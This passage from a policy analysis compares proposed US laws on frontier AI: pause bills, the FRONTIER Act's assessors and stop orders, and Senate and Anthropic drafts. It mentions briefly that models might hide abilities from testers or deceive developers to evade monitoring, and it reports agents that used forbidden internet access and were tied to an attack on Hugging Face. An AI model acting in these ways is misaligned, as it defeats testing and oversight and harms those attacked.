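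The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so the sponsors evidently expect companies to repair some models instead of destroying them. But a ban on possession could make those models illegal before the department had hired anyone to supervise the repairs. The sponsors' summaries do not mention a grace period, which would solve this.

The repairs might be difficult in any case. A model that can find flaws in a program to fix them can usually find flaws to exploit, and one that writes excellent software can write software for training AI. Developers can teach a model to refuse certain requests, but the ability may remain. Removing it could make the model worse at ordinary programming, one of the main things people pay for.

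### How the pause would end

Landes reported that the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. The pause would therefore affect smaller developers than that bill's testing requirement would, and restrict them more.

The moratorium in S. 4214 would end only if Congress passed another law. Under S. 5493, a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence could end the pause by starting work and establishing clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The sponsors' summaries give no deadline for this. The Department of Homeland Security, the newest cabinet department, opened within months of its creation in 2002, but it was built largely from existing agencies. The AI department would have to recruit scarce specialists, many from the companies it regulated, and write rules with little precedent.

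The pause would last until those rules existed, whatever the reason for the delay. Congress could prolong it by refusing to fund the department, and the Senate could delay the rules by not confirming a secretary. Companies could sue over an unreasonable delay, but a court would be unlikely to write the rules itself.

The president would have even more influence. Trump told the United Nations on September 22, "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams, which thought he did not know the term's technical meaning. A secretary who shared his outlook could publish undemanding rules within weeks and let development resume, while one who agreed with Sanders could take years over the rules or write ones that no developer could meet.

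Sanders and Casar have proposed a board of AI experts to give the department independent scientific advice. The board would only advise, according to the sponsors' summaries, but it could embarrass a secretary who ignored it.

### What would win approval

After the pause, a company would need government authorization to develop or distribute an advanced model and further approval before deploying it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The department could inspect powerful models before release and order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it.

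A company applying to develop a model would have no finished model to test, so it would have to submit other evidence, such as tests of earlier or smaller models, a forecast of the new model's abilities, and a description of security measures. Such forecasts can be badly wrong because some abilities appear unexpectedly as models grow. The department might authorize training in stages and require tests at each one, so that it could stop a run if something alarming appeared.

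At the deployment stage, officials could examine the model itself. The sponsors promise "clear rules and model review processes", but their summaries don't specify what result a model must achieve, which tests it must take or how certain the department must be. Drug law gives officials more direction by requiring "substantial evidence" that a drug works, including evidence from well-controlled studies, and the FDA fills in the details. Under the Sanders–Casar plan, the department would apparently choose the type of evidence as well as the details.

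The bill's prohibitions suggest that an applicant would at least have to convince the department that its model was not superintelligent and had none of the six precursor characteristics. Showing that a model has an ability is much easier than showing that it lacks one. A single successful break-in shows that a model can hack, but a hundred failed attempts could mean that it can't, that the testers prompted it badly, or that it was hiding what it could do.

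A company might apply to release a model that refuses every request to break into a computer. Officials might approve it if they judged it by its behavior, but if they judged it by its abilities, they would test a version without the refusals and might find that it is highly skilled at hacking. The first precursor characteristic concerns a system's "capacity", which favors the stricter approach of judging abilities. But if the department applied that approach strictly enough, it might never approve a frontier model, and the temporary pause would become permanent in practice.

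Congress has reason to leave such choices to a department, because testing methods change faster than statutes and a score written into law in 2026 could be meaningless by 2028. Even so, the sponsors could have set some principles, such as independent testing or a maximum acceptable risk of mass casualties. Without them, neither a developer nor a member of Congress deciding how to vote could tell from the bill whether approval would be routine or impossible.

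### Prison and the "corporate death penalty"

The penalties are the harshest in any of the main bills. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the punishment for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The 2024 bill from Romney and his colleagues would have set a maximum of 10 years, and only for people who acted knowingly.

Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". According to MeriTalk, the government could force a company to dissolve, cancel its charter and permanently stop it from doing business. American companies ordinarily get their charters from a state, but Schlangen's article refers to "federally chartered AI companies" under the bill. A federal charter, more familiar from national banks, would give the federal government a charter it could revoke. Tom's Guide reported that companies could also forfeit intellectual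 property and other assets connected with a violation.

The prison terms would apply to certain company decision-makers, and to individuals unaffiliated with a company, who recklessly violated the law. The heaviest punishment seems aimed at executives, not at the engineers who follow their instructions. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowing of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and going ahead anyway, even without intending the result or being certain of it.

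The precursor characteristics strengthen Schlangen's objection to this standard. Before training a new model, no executive can be sure what it will be able to do. But an executive whose last model could hack into computers knows that a larger one will probably be able to as well. Approving the next training run might be reckless even if the company hoped to remove the ability later. Someone outside the industry who downloaded an open model after reading about its hacking skills might have a similar problem.

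A standard of intent would be easy to evade, however, because few executives want to build a system that escapes human control, and almost any of them could truthfully tell a jury so. The danger that worries Sanders and Casar comes mostly from people who see a risk and accept it because their competitors are doing the same, and that is close to the legal meaning of recklessness. The recklessness standard would be easier to defend if the bill were clearer about what it prohibits, as the Constitution requires of criminal laws.

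Prosecutions would probably be rare, because the government would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a model had a prohibited ability, and the company's lawyers could call experts to dispute every test. The approval process would avoid this difficulty by putting the burden of proof on the developer.

### Lost benefits and development abroad

A halt would also delay any benefits the next models could bring. Trump made a version of this argument at the United Nations, saying he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution". The abilities that the bill singles out are among the most useful as well as the most dangerous. The study that InfoCom described, whose authors include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that automated AI research could escape human oversight, but also considered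 the possibility that it would greatly speed up scientific and industrial discoveries.

How much the public would lose depends on how officials read the bill. If existing products stayed available, the main loss would be improvements that the department delayed or refused to approve. If the precursor provisions covered existing products, people would also lose tools they already use for programming, research and cybersecurity. Hospitals and power companies would be more exposed to attack if their defenders had to give up AI while criminals kept using copies of open models.

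The sponsors reply that the pause is temporary and that the danger far outweighs the harm from waiting. Someone who thinks the next few models might kill millions of people would accept a delay of two or three years in new medicines. The reply is weaker for the prohibition on precursor characteristics. Schlangen describes that prohibition separately from the pause, so it would apparently remain after the department opened. In that case, the country would forgo the benefits of automated research until Congress changed the law.

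Another worry is that other countries would keep developing AI. The Trump administration sees AI as part of a strategic competition with China, as Landes noted, and a halt in the United States would give Chinese developers time to catch up. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were also pausing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites both statements as support for action, but neither Sanders bill includes their condition, so the halts would begin in the United States whatever others did.

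S. 5493 would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, coordinate with allies and use measures such as export controls to prevent anyone from building it. The case for the United States stopping first is that an uncontrollable system would be dangerous whoever built it, and that the United States is more likely to persuade China to stop if it has already stopped. But China might equally use the time to take the lead. An agreement would also need a way for each side to check that the other was not training models in secret, and the sponsors do not propose one in their summaries.

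The United States could restrict chip exports without China's consent. Denying other countries advanced chips could slow their developers while American developers were idle, although foreign developers could still use the chips they already had and any their own manufacturers produced. S. 4214 would be stricter on exports because it orders the Secretary of Commerce to ban the shipments, while the sponsors' summaries of S. 5493 list export controls only as one of several policies to pursue. A short pause would probably leave the American lead largely intact. The longer the new department took to write its rules, the more that lead would depend on the chip controls and on whether China had agreed to stop.

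## The FRONTIER Act: outside assessors and emergency stop orders

The FRONTIER Act would rely on published safety plans, outside assessors for the biggest companies and emergency stop orders from the Secretary of Commerce. It would not require federal approval for advanced AI development, whereas Sanders and Casar would halt that development until a federal department is ready to approve it.

Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, with two more sponsors from each party. Obernolte studied AI in graduate school and founded a video game company before entering politics, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026).

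Seven weeks earlier, the two had released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which also covered jobs, cybersecurity and research (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). H.R. 9925 keeps the draft's rules for frontier models, including the licensed assessors and the standard they apply, but drops the whistleblower protections. The draft's transparency and auditing rules would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), but H.R. 9925 has no expiry date.

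### Three sizes of developer

The bill covers a developer once it starts training a model above the threshold of 10^26 operations. The developer's level of duties then depends on its revenue and AI spending over the previous three years, including those of its affiliates. Each level includes the duties of the levels below it.

| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duties added at this level |
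|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | A public report on each new model; incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | A published safety framework, a yearly audit, registration, quarterly summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO) |

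A developer has to pass both the revenue test and the spending test to move up a level. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion but sold almost nothing would stay at the bottom, with no duty to write a safety framework or hire an assessor. This is a gap, because a company without products can still train a dangerous model and use it internally.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Most of the bill's duties concern "catastrophic risk". U.S. Congress defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

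- gives help that is not publicly available with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The single-incident rule leaves out harm that builds up gradually. If criminals used a model to commit 10,000 separate frauds of $200,000 each, the victims would lose $2 billion, but no single fraud would come close to the threshold. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, including military use of a model, however dangerous.

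Developers must report a wider class of events, called critical safety incidents. These include theft of a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. A developer has 72 hours to report an incident to the Commerce Department after learning enough to reasonably believe it happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell law enforcement within 24 hours of discovering it.

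OpenAI would probably have had to report the July attack on Hugging Face as a loss of control, a term the bill doesn't define or limit to cases of great damage. The company disclosed the link publicly a day after its staff connected their agents to the attack, so it would have met a 72-hour deadline counted from that discovery. Prosecutors could argue that the 72 hours began in late May, when one team noticed the forbidden internet access. The company could reply that noticing the access didn't give it a reasonable belief that it had lost control.

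### Safety frameworks and yearly audits

A large developer would have to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". It would have to explain how the company decides which abilities are dangerous, how it tests for them, how it uses the results when deciding whether to release a model or use it internally, and how it protects its model weights. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements within 180 days of enactment. The first frameworks would be due after a year.

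Several companies already publish documents like this voluntarily. The bill would make them enforceable, with fines of up to $1 million a day for a developer that breaks its own framework. For example, if a company has committed not to release a model capable of helping an amateur make a virus until certain safeguards work, it could be fined for releasing one without them.

A developer could still change its framework, and would have 30 days after a significant change to publish its reasons. It could therefore loosen a rule, release the model the next day and explain the change a month later. Only the federal minimum requirements would limit such changes, and their strictness would depend on the Under Secretary.

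An outside auditor would check each year whether the company had followed its framework. The company would choose and pay the auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the findings. The auditor would see unredacted records, on the company's premises if necessary. The company would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

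Every three months, large developers would also send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These summaries might be the government's only regular source of information about unreleased prototypes like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, but they would cover only risks the developer had noticed.

### How an assessor wins and loses a license

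A company could pass its yearly audit by faithfully following a bad framework. An IVO would judge whether the framework and the company's other precautions are adequate, but only very large developers would have to hire one.

To get a license, an organization would have to submit a plan to the Under Secretary describing its tests and measurements, how it will prescribe corrections and check that companies make them, how it will keep its methods up to date, and who will do the work. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate "to ensure" that the models it assesses reach an acceptable level of risk mitigation. No applicant could meet that test if it were read literally, because an assessor can only recommend changes.

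The IVO would have access to the company's unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months, it would send a report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. The company would have 14 days to explain how it was responding to any recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven days to judge whether the response was enough. If new information undermined a favorable finding, the IVO would have seven days to report it. If the IVO decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

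The bill sets no fine for failing an assessment. A very large developer could owe up to $1 million a day for not hiring an IVO, withholding records, skipping a report or misrepresenting the facts. But a company that answered every letter on time would apparently owe nothing, even if it rejected every recommendation. The Under Secretary could write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but breaking them is not on the bill's list of violations that carry a fine. Publicity might put more pressure on the company, since it would have to publish a redacted version of each report.

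The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if its plan proved misleading or if the IVO seriously departed from the plan, lost its independence, let its methods become obsolete or neglected its duties. The IVO would also lose its license if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable risk mitigation, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

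That exception gives assessors a good reason to issue warnings, because a warning on file protects their license. But an assessor that annoyed a client could lose much of its business to a more lenient competitor, because few companies have revenue above $5 billion and spend $10 billion on AI. The bill mostly leaves rules against such conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary. Fathom, a group that welcomed the bill, counts the prospect of a competitive market among the bill's strengths. Competition could improve testing methods, but companies choosing an assessor may care more about getting a favorable report. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether IVOs were independent.

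A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic risks in the models it assessed, even if it had been careless. The only exception would be for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

The system would also start slowly. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have to hire an IVO within a year after the first one with room for clients is licensed. Even if that IVO were licensed the day the rules were issued, a developer could wait about 18 months after enactment to hire one, and the first report could come six months after that. The bill authorizes no money for this work apart from fees to cover the cost of registering developers. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation,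 according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

### Weighing benefits against risk

The assessors would apply a standard that the bill calls "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer meets it if its precautions are adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. The standard therefore sets no maximum for the risk.

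In a hypothetical case with invented figures, an assessor expects a model to bring $60 billion in benefits over the next year, mostly through faster drug research and cheaper software. The assessor also sees a 1% chance that someone will use the model in that year to make a virus that kills 100,000 people, which is an average of 1,000 deaths. At $13 million per life, close to the value American regulators use, the risk comes to $13 billion. The benefits are more than four times as large, so the model passes.

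Few people would call a 1% chance of 100,000 deaths safe. Suppose a $100 million safeguard would cut that chance to 0.1%. It would prevent 900 deaths on average, but the standard would not require it because the benefits already outweigh the risk.

A hypothetical model that is 100 times safer, with a 0.01% chance of the same attack, would fail if it were useful only to a few specialists and expected to bring $100 million in benefits, because its risk would come to $130 million.

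The result also depends heavily on guesses. If the first model's assessor had put the chance of an attack at 5%, the risk would have been $65 billion and the model would have failed. Tests are unlikely to show which figure is right. Including human extinction makes the problem worse. At the same value per life, eight billion lives come to about $100 quadrillion, so even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would outweigh $60 billion in benefits. Assessors might fail every frontier model or pass nearly all of them, depending on how seriously they took that possibility.

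The bill doesn't set a value for a life or a method for estimating probabilities. Each IVO would propose its own approach in its plan, subject to the Under Secretary's approval. The comparison also favors the developer in one respect, because every kind of benefit seems to count in a model's favor but only catastrophic risks count against it. The 10,000 frauds would not count against the model, even if sales of the software that made them possible counted as a benefit.

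There is a reasonable case for weighing benefits. A fixed ceiling on risk could keep a model that would save a million lives off the market because it might kill a thousand people. The FDA already weighs benefits against risks for drugs with dangerous side effects. But patients who take a risky drug usually stand to gain from it, whereas the people who die in an epidemic may never have used the model.

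### How a stop order works

A stop order requires an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". An order could cover all uses of a model or only some, such as access by particular customers.

The process starts with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard. If the danger is too imminent to wait, the Secretary can skip these steps but must explain why in writing. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it.

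Suppose the Secretary issues a provisional order on March 1. The developer has until March 11 to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary has until April 10 to hold the hearing and decide. The Secretary must hand over the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it, a phrase the bill does not define. The order lapses on April 15, after 45 days, or a week after the Secretary rules on the hearing, whichever comes first.

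To keep the model off after that, the Secretary must issue a final order while the provisional one is still in force. The final order needs a full written finding, with facts and reasons, that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. If the department has published methods for judging such risks, the Secretary must also apply them and attach the results. A final order issued on April 15 would lapse after 90 days, on July 14. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts.

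If the Secretary misses the April 15 deadline, a final order is no longer possible, and the Secretary cannot issue another provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different. Officials would have about six weeks to turn a suspicion about a new model into a finding that could hold up in court.

The bill's procedures lighten the government's burden of proof. The hearing is held inside the Commerce Department, before the Secretary who issued the order or an officer the Secretary chooses. No court can review a provisional order until there is a final one, unless the developer claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. Once the order is final, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., but the court can set the order aside only if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. In practice, the developer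 would have to show that the Secretary had acted unreasonably. The order would normally stay in force during the case.

Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid it by retraining the model slightly and renaming it. Copies of an open model would be harder to stop, because the order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them. That probably excludes a stranger who downloaded the weights before the order was issued.

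### What a developer must do before release

No official or assessor has to approve a model before its release. An IVO that thought a company's precautions were inadequate could not block the release, but it could recommend changes and, if the danger were imminent, ask the Secretary for a stop order.

The bill requires every frontier developer to publish a report on a new or substantially changed model before or at its release. The report must cover the model's intended uses and restrictions, along with the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details. The fine for knowingly making false statements could reach $1 million a day.

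Large developers must also have registered with the Under Secretary, which involves disclosing owners and contacts and paying a fee. They must follow their own frameworks in deciding whether to release the model. The bill effectively requires them to test for safety before release. Smaller developers must report only the risk assessments they have carried out under a framework. Since they don't need a framework, they could release a model above the threshold without assessing its risks, as long as their report was honest about it.

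### State laws and Trahan's revision

Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risks. States could still enforce general laws, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names laws in California, New York and Illinois as the kind the clause is aimed at. Whether the clause would block those laws is less certain than the summary suggests, because a court might decide that duties already in force are not "new."

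Section 9 would bar states from enacting the core provisions of Utah's HB 286, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) noted. The bill, from the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. It died in the state senate this year.

The ban on state incident reporting is also broader than the federal duty that would replace it. The ban covers safety incidents involving any "AI model", while H.R. 9925 requires reports only about frontier models. Read literally, the ban would stop a state from requiring reports about smaller models that no federal rule covers.

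The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but wants state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements are ready, according to a statement archived by Capitol Releases. Section 9 has no delayed effective date, so developers could go a year without state requirements before they had to publish a federal framework, and longer before an IVO assessed it.

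The June draft would have overridden a wider range of state laws than H.R. 9925, but only for three years, while H.R. 9925's preemption is permanent. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the draft's preemption a "generational mistake", Roll Call (2026) reported. Fiefia was still criticizing the three-year period at a panel on December 1, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI," according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

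Trahan has since moved toward the critics' position. On November 19 she released a summary of a revised bill that would make the federal rules a minimum standard, overriding weaker state laws but letting states keep more protective ones. She had not released the full text by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement.

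Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The bill they introduced together in July is still the only published version.

Under a federal floor, someone would have to decide which state laws are more protective, a question that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raised. Suppose a state required incident reports within 24 hours but had no rules on audits. A court could call that law stronger than the federal one because of its deadline, or weaker because it doesn't cover audits, unless the bill required judges to compare the laws one provision at a time.

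### Too weak or too heavy

Critics who want a stronger bill object to preemption and to the lack of whistleblower protections. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* raised both points in July. An online critique, *Congress moves at tech pace*, noted that the bill would let members of the public report incidents confidentially. An employee could use that channel, but the bill would not stop her employer from firing her for it. The omission is hard to defend because the quarterly summaries and incident reports both depend on companies being candid, and employees are often the first to know when they aren't.

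Trahan tells critics of preemption that she and Obernolte listened. Between June and July, they narrowed the preemption to the catastrophic risks that the bill addresses, and the consumer group Public Knowledge, which had objected to the draft, now supports the bill, according to Trahan's office.

The technology industry's main concern is different rules in different states. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told the December panel that the goal should be one consistent national standard, Keith reported. Trahan's revision would make such a standard less likely. Schruers also said lawmakers should first define what an audit would measure and which standards companies must meet. That is a fair criticism of the IVO provisions, since two competent assessors could weigh the same model's benefits and risks and reach opposite conclusions.

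Obernolte answers the charge of overregulation by saying the bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models", as quoted in The Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. The three levels support him, because a start-up that trains only smaller models would have no obligations to the federal government under the bill. He also said the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road", which is true of the deadlines and reports but not of the standard that assessors would apply.

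For a large company, the stop order is probably the most alarming part of the bill. A developer earning $100 million a day from one model could lose $4.5 billion during a 45-day provisional order before any court could review the evidence, and the bill offers no compensation if the Secretary is wrong. But the bill also gives companies some protection, because stop orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A president could not avoid the hearing and the deadlines by using another emergency power for that purpose.

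## The Senate negotiations and Anthropic's draft bill

Two proposals that have not been introduced would give federal judges a larger role in blocking a model than the FRONTIER Act's stop orders would. Three senators were negotiating one of them in September 2026: Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee; John Thune, the Republican majority leader; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The AI company Anthropic circulated the other among congressional offices. The senators never published a text, so the public knows about their bill only from their remarks and from aides and lobbyists who spoke to reporters anonymously.

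### Three weeks in September

The new bill built on an AI bill that Thune and Klobuchar had gotten through committee in the previous Congress, aides said in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Cruz had scheduled a markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it, before the August recess. He canceled it to concentrate on child safety, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

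In early September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone within a decade. LaCasse (2026), writing for the privacy association IAPP, reported that people close to the talks said his resignation was a large part of the motive for the bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that on September 10 the senators were considering introducing it the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described them as divided over how far to go.

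Reuters published the first details that day, which CNA carried as *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. A second story followed a few days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The senators were debating a bill along these lines:

- developers of the most capable models would owe a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks;
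- the Secretary of Commerce could ask a developer for proof that it was taking reasonable steps;
- the Secretary could send government auditors to test a company's products;
- the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court;
- states could not enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as a model helping someone design a nuclear or biological weapon.

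### Reasonable care and proof of safety

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm others. Drivers owe one to pedestrians. If a sober, attentive driver within the speed limit hits and kills a child who runs into the road, the driver has usually not breached the duty, because it concerns the driver's conduct. A duty to show that a model is safe concerns the model itself, so a developer could take all reasonable care and still fail to meet it.

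Courts often decide what is reasonable by comparing the burden of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in 1947. If B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss, leaving out the precaution is negligent when B is less than P × L. If the precaution would only reduce the probability, P is that reduction.

Under the formula, a developer that skipped the hypothetical model's $100 million safeguard would breach its duty of care. The safeguard would prevent 900 deaths on average, which would cost $11.7 billion at $13 million per life. The FRONTIER Act's assessors, however, could pass the model without the safeguard.

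With the safeguard, the model would still cause 100 deaths on average. If nothing else could reduce the risk at a reasonable price, the developer would have met its duty and could release the model. Under the formula, keeping the model off the market would not be a reasonable precaution, since it would give up $60 billion in benefits to avoid an expected loss of $1.3 billion. An authority that required proof of safety might still refuse to allow the release.

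In an ordinary negligence lawsuit, the injured person can sue only after the injury and has to prove that the defendant was careless. Under the senators' version, the Secretary could ask a developer for proof of care before anything had gone wrong. The developer would then need records of its tests and safeguards, and an explanation of why it had rejected others. This would put some of the burden of proof on developers, but they would have to prove that they had been careful rather than that their AI was safe.

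### What "reasonable" would mean

Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable," and the whole duty depends on that word. Other developers' practices are the easiest measure but a poor one, because only a few companies train the most capable models, and if they all skip the same precaution, skipping it becomes normal. Courts do not have to accept an industry's habits. In 1932 a federal appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs lacked working radios to pick up the forecast, although most tug operators did not supply them. Judges knew what a radio did, but they would have much more trouble deciding whether a developer should have run ten more tests for hidden abilities, because specialists disagree about whether the tests work.

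The Commerce Department could answer such questions in advance by writing rules. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Commerce Committee's top Democrat, wanted the department to have that authority, according to *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails* (Kight, 2026). Thune worried that it would give the executive branch too much power. His concern is reasonable, since a president could use vague rulemaking powers to punish a company or favor its rival. But without rules, developers would learn what the duty required one case at a time, from a secretary's reaction to their evidence or from a judge. The executive would still have plenty of discretion, and outsiders would find it harder to see how officials were using it.

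The duty might also have missed the most relevant recent case, the Hugging Face attack, because Reuters' sources spoke of designing "products" and blocking their "release" and did not mention internal prototypes. If a duty of care covered internal use, it could suit that incident well, because investigators could ask whether a careful company would have acted on the first warning signs in late May.

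### Testing and the courts

Klobuchar said in her statement to Reuters that the legislation she sought included "requiring developers to work with government experts to verify and test models". The draft did not yet require this. On September 23, Thune told Kight that companies could opt into testing before release and Democrats wanted to make it mandatory.

It is unclear how this fits with the government auditors Reuters had described the week before. The senators may have dropped the auditors. Or the Secretary may have been able to send them at any time, while a developer could release a model without any government test if it had not heard from the Secretary. In that second case, the government would probably test the models that already worried it and miss the ones whose dangers only a test would reveal.

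The role of the courts was also unsettled. In the first Reuters account, the government would block a model and the company could then challenge the decision. The company would have to go to court, and its model might stay off the market during the case. If the government instead had to ask a judge for an order, the model would stay available until the judge granted it. Reuters' sources said the senators were still discussing how much power the government would have.

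Cruz hinted at his preference on September 29, when he objected to a different bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. Warner had asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set binding technical standards, and would have required developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Cruz said the bill gave the board and the department too much authority and that he preferred a role for "independent judges", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). His objection was mainly about who would have the power to act on the board's findings, rather than about the access requirement.

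Cruz also insisted that any federal standard deal with what he called a patchwork of state laws. Cantwell opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak, Roll Call reported. A strong federal standard could in principle satisfy both senators, but Cantwell's idea of one included independent testing and department rules, the provisions that Cruz and Thune resisted.

### Where the talks stood by December

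Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by September 29. Cruz told them, "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". He said any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress.

Cantwell had given the negotiators her views but was not taking part in the talks in mid-September. On October 7 she released her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Klobuchar had been trying to recruit her as a cosponsor, so a separate plan was a bad sign for the joint bill.

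Anthropic may have contributed to the delay. The market-news service Newsquawk (2026) relayed a report from Punchbowl, a Capitol Hill newsletter, that the three senators had been close to proposing a bill until disagreements with the company put it on hold. The report relied on unnamed sources, and the headline gave no details of the disagreements. The company can't be blamed for the whole failure, since Thune had already named two disputes between the parties.

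The senators had not introduced a bill by early December. Boston 25 News reported on November 20 that Cruz was talking about the next Congress, where he hoped the parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk". He will stop chairing the committee in January, and Cantwell would normally succeed him. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues, four short of the 60 needed to end debate, so they will still need some Republican votes. Lawmakers had not agreed on whether federal rules should override state ones, the Associated Press reported on December 4.

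### Anthropic's bill

On October 16 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been giving to congressional offices. Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the draft, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. It described the draft as a legislative version of the "Advanced AI Framework" it had published in June.

The draft resembles the FRONTIER Act in many ways. Developers of frontier models would have to write safety frameworks, publish a report on each new model, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. The House bill lacks the whistleblower protections. Independent evaluators would periodically assess each developer and its models. The developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the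 result.

The evaluators would have to register with the department but, unlike the FRONTIER Act's IVOs, would not need a license. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called licensing the bare minimum, because without it auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Licensed assessors would also compete for clients, but a lenient one would risk its license. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, collects comments from Bullock and other critics.

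An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have 72 hours after completing its assessment to tell the department, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. If the 72 hours start only at completion, an evaluator that found such a risk in the first week of a two-month assessment could lawfully wait until the end to report it.

### What the government would have to prove

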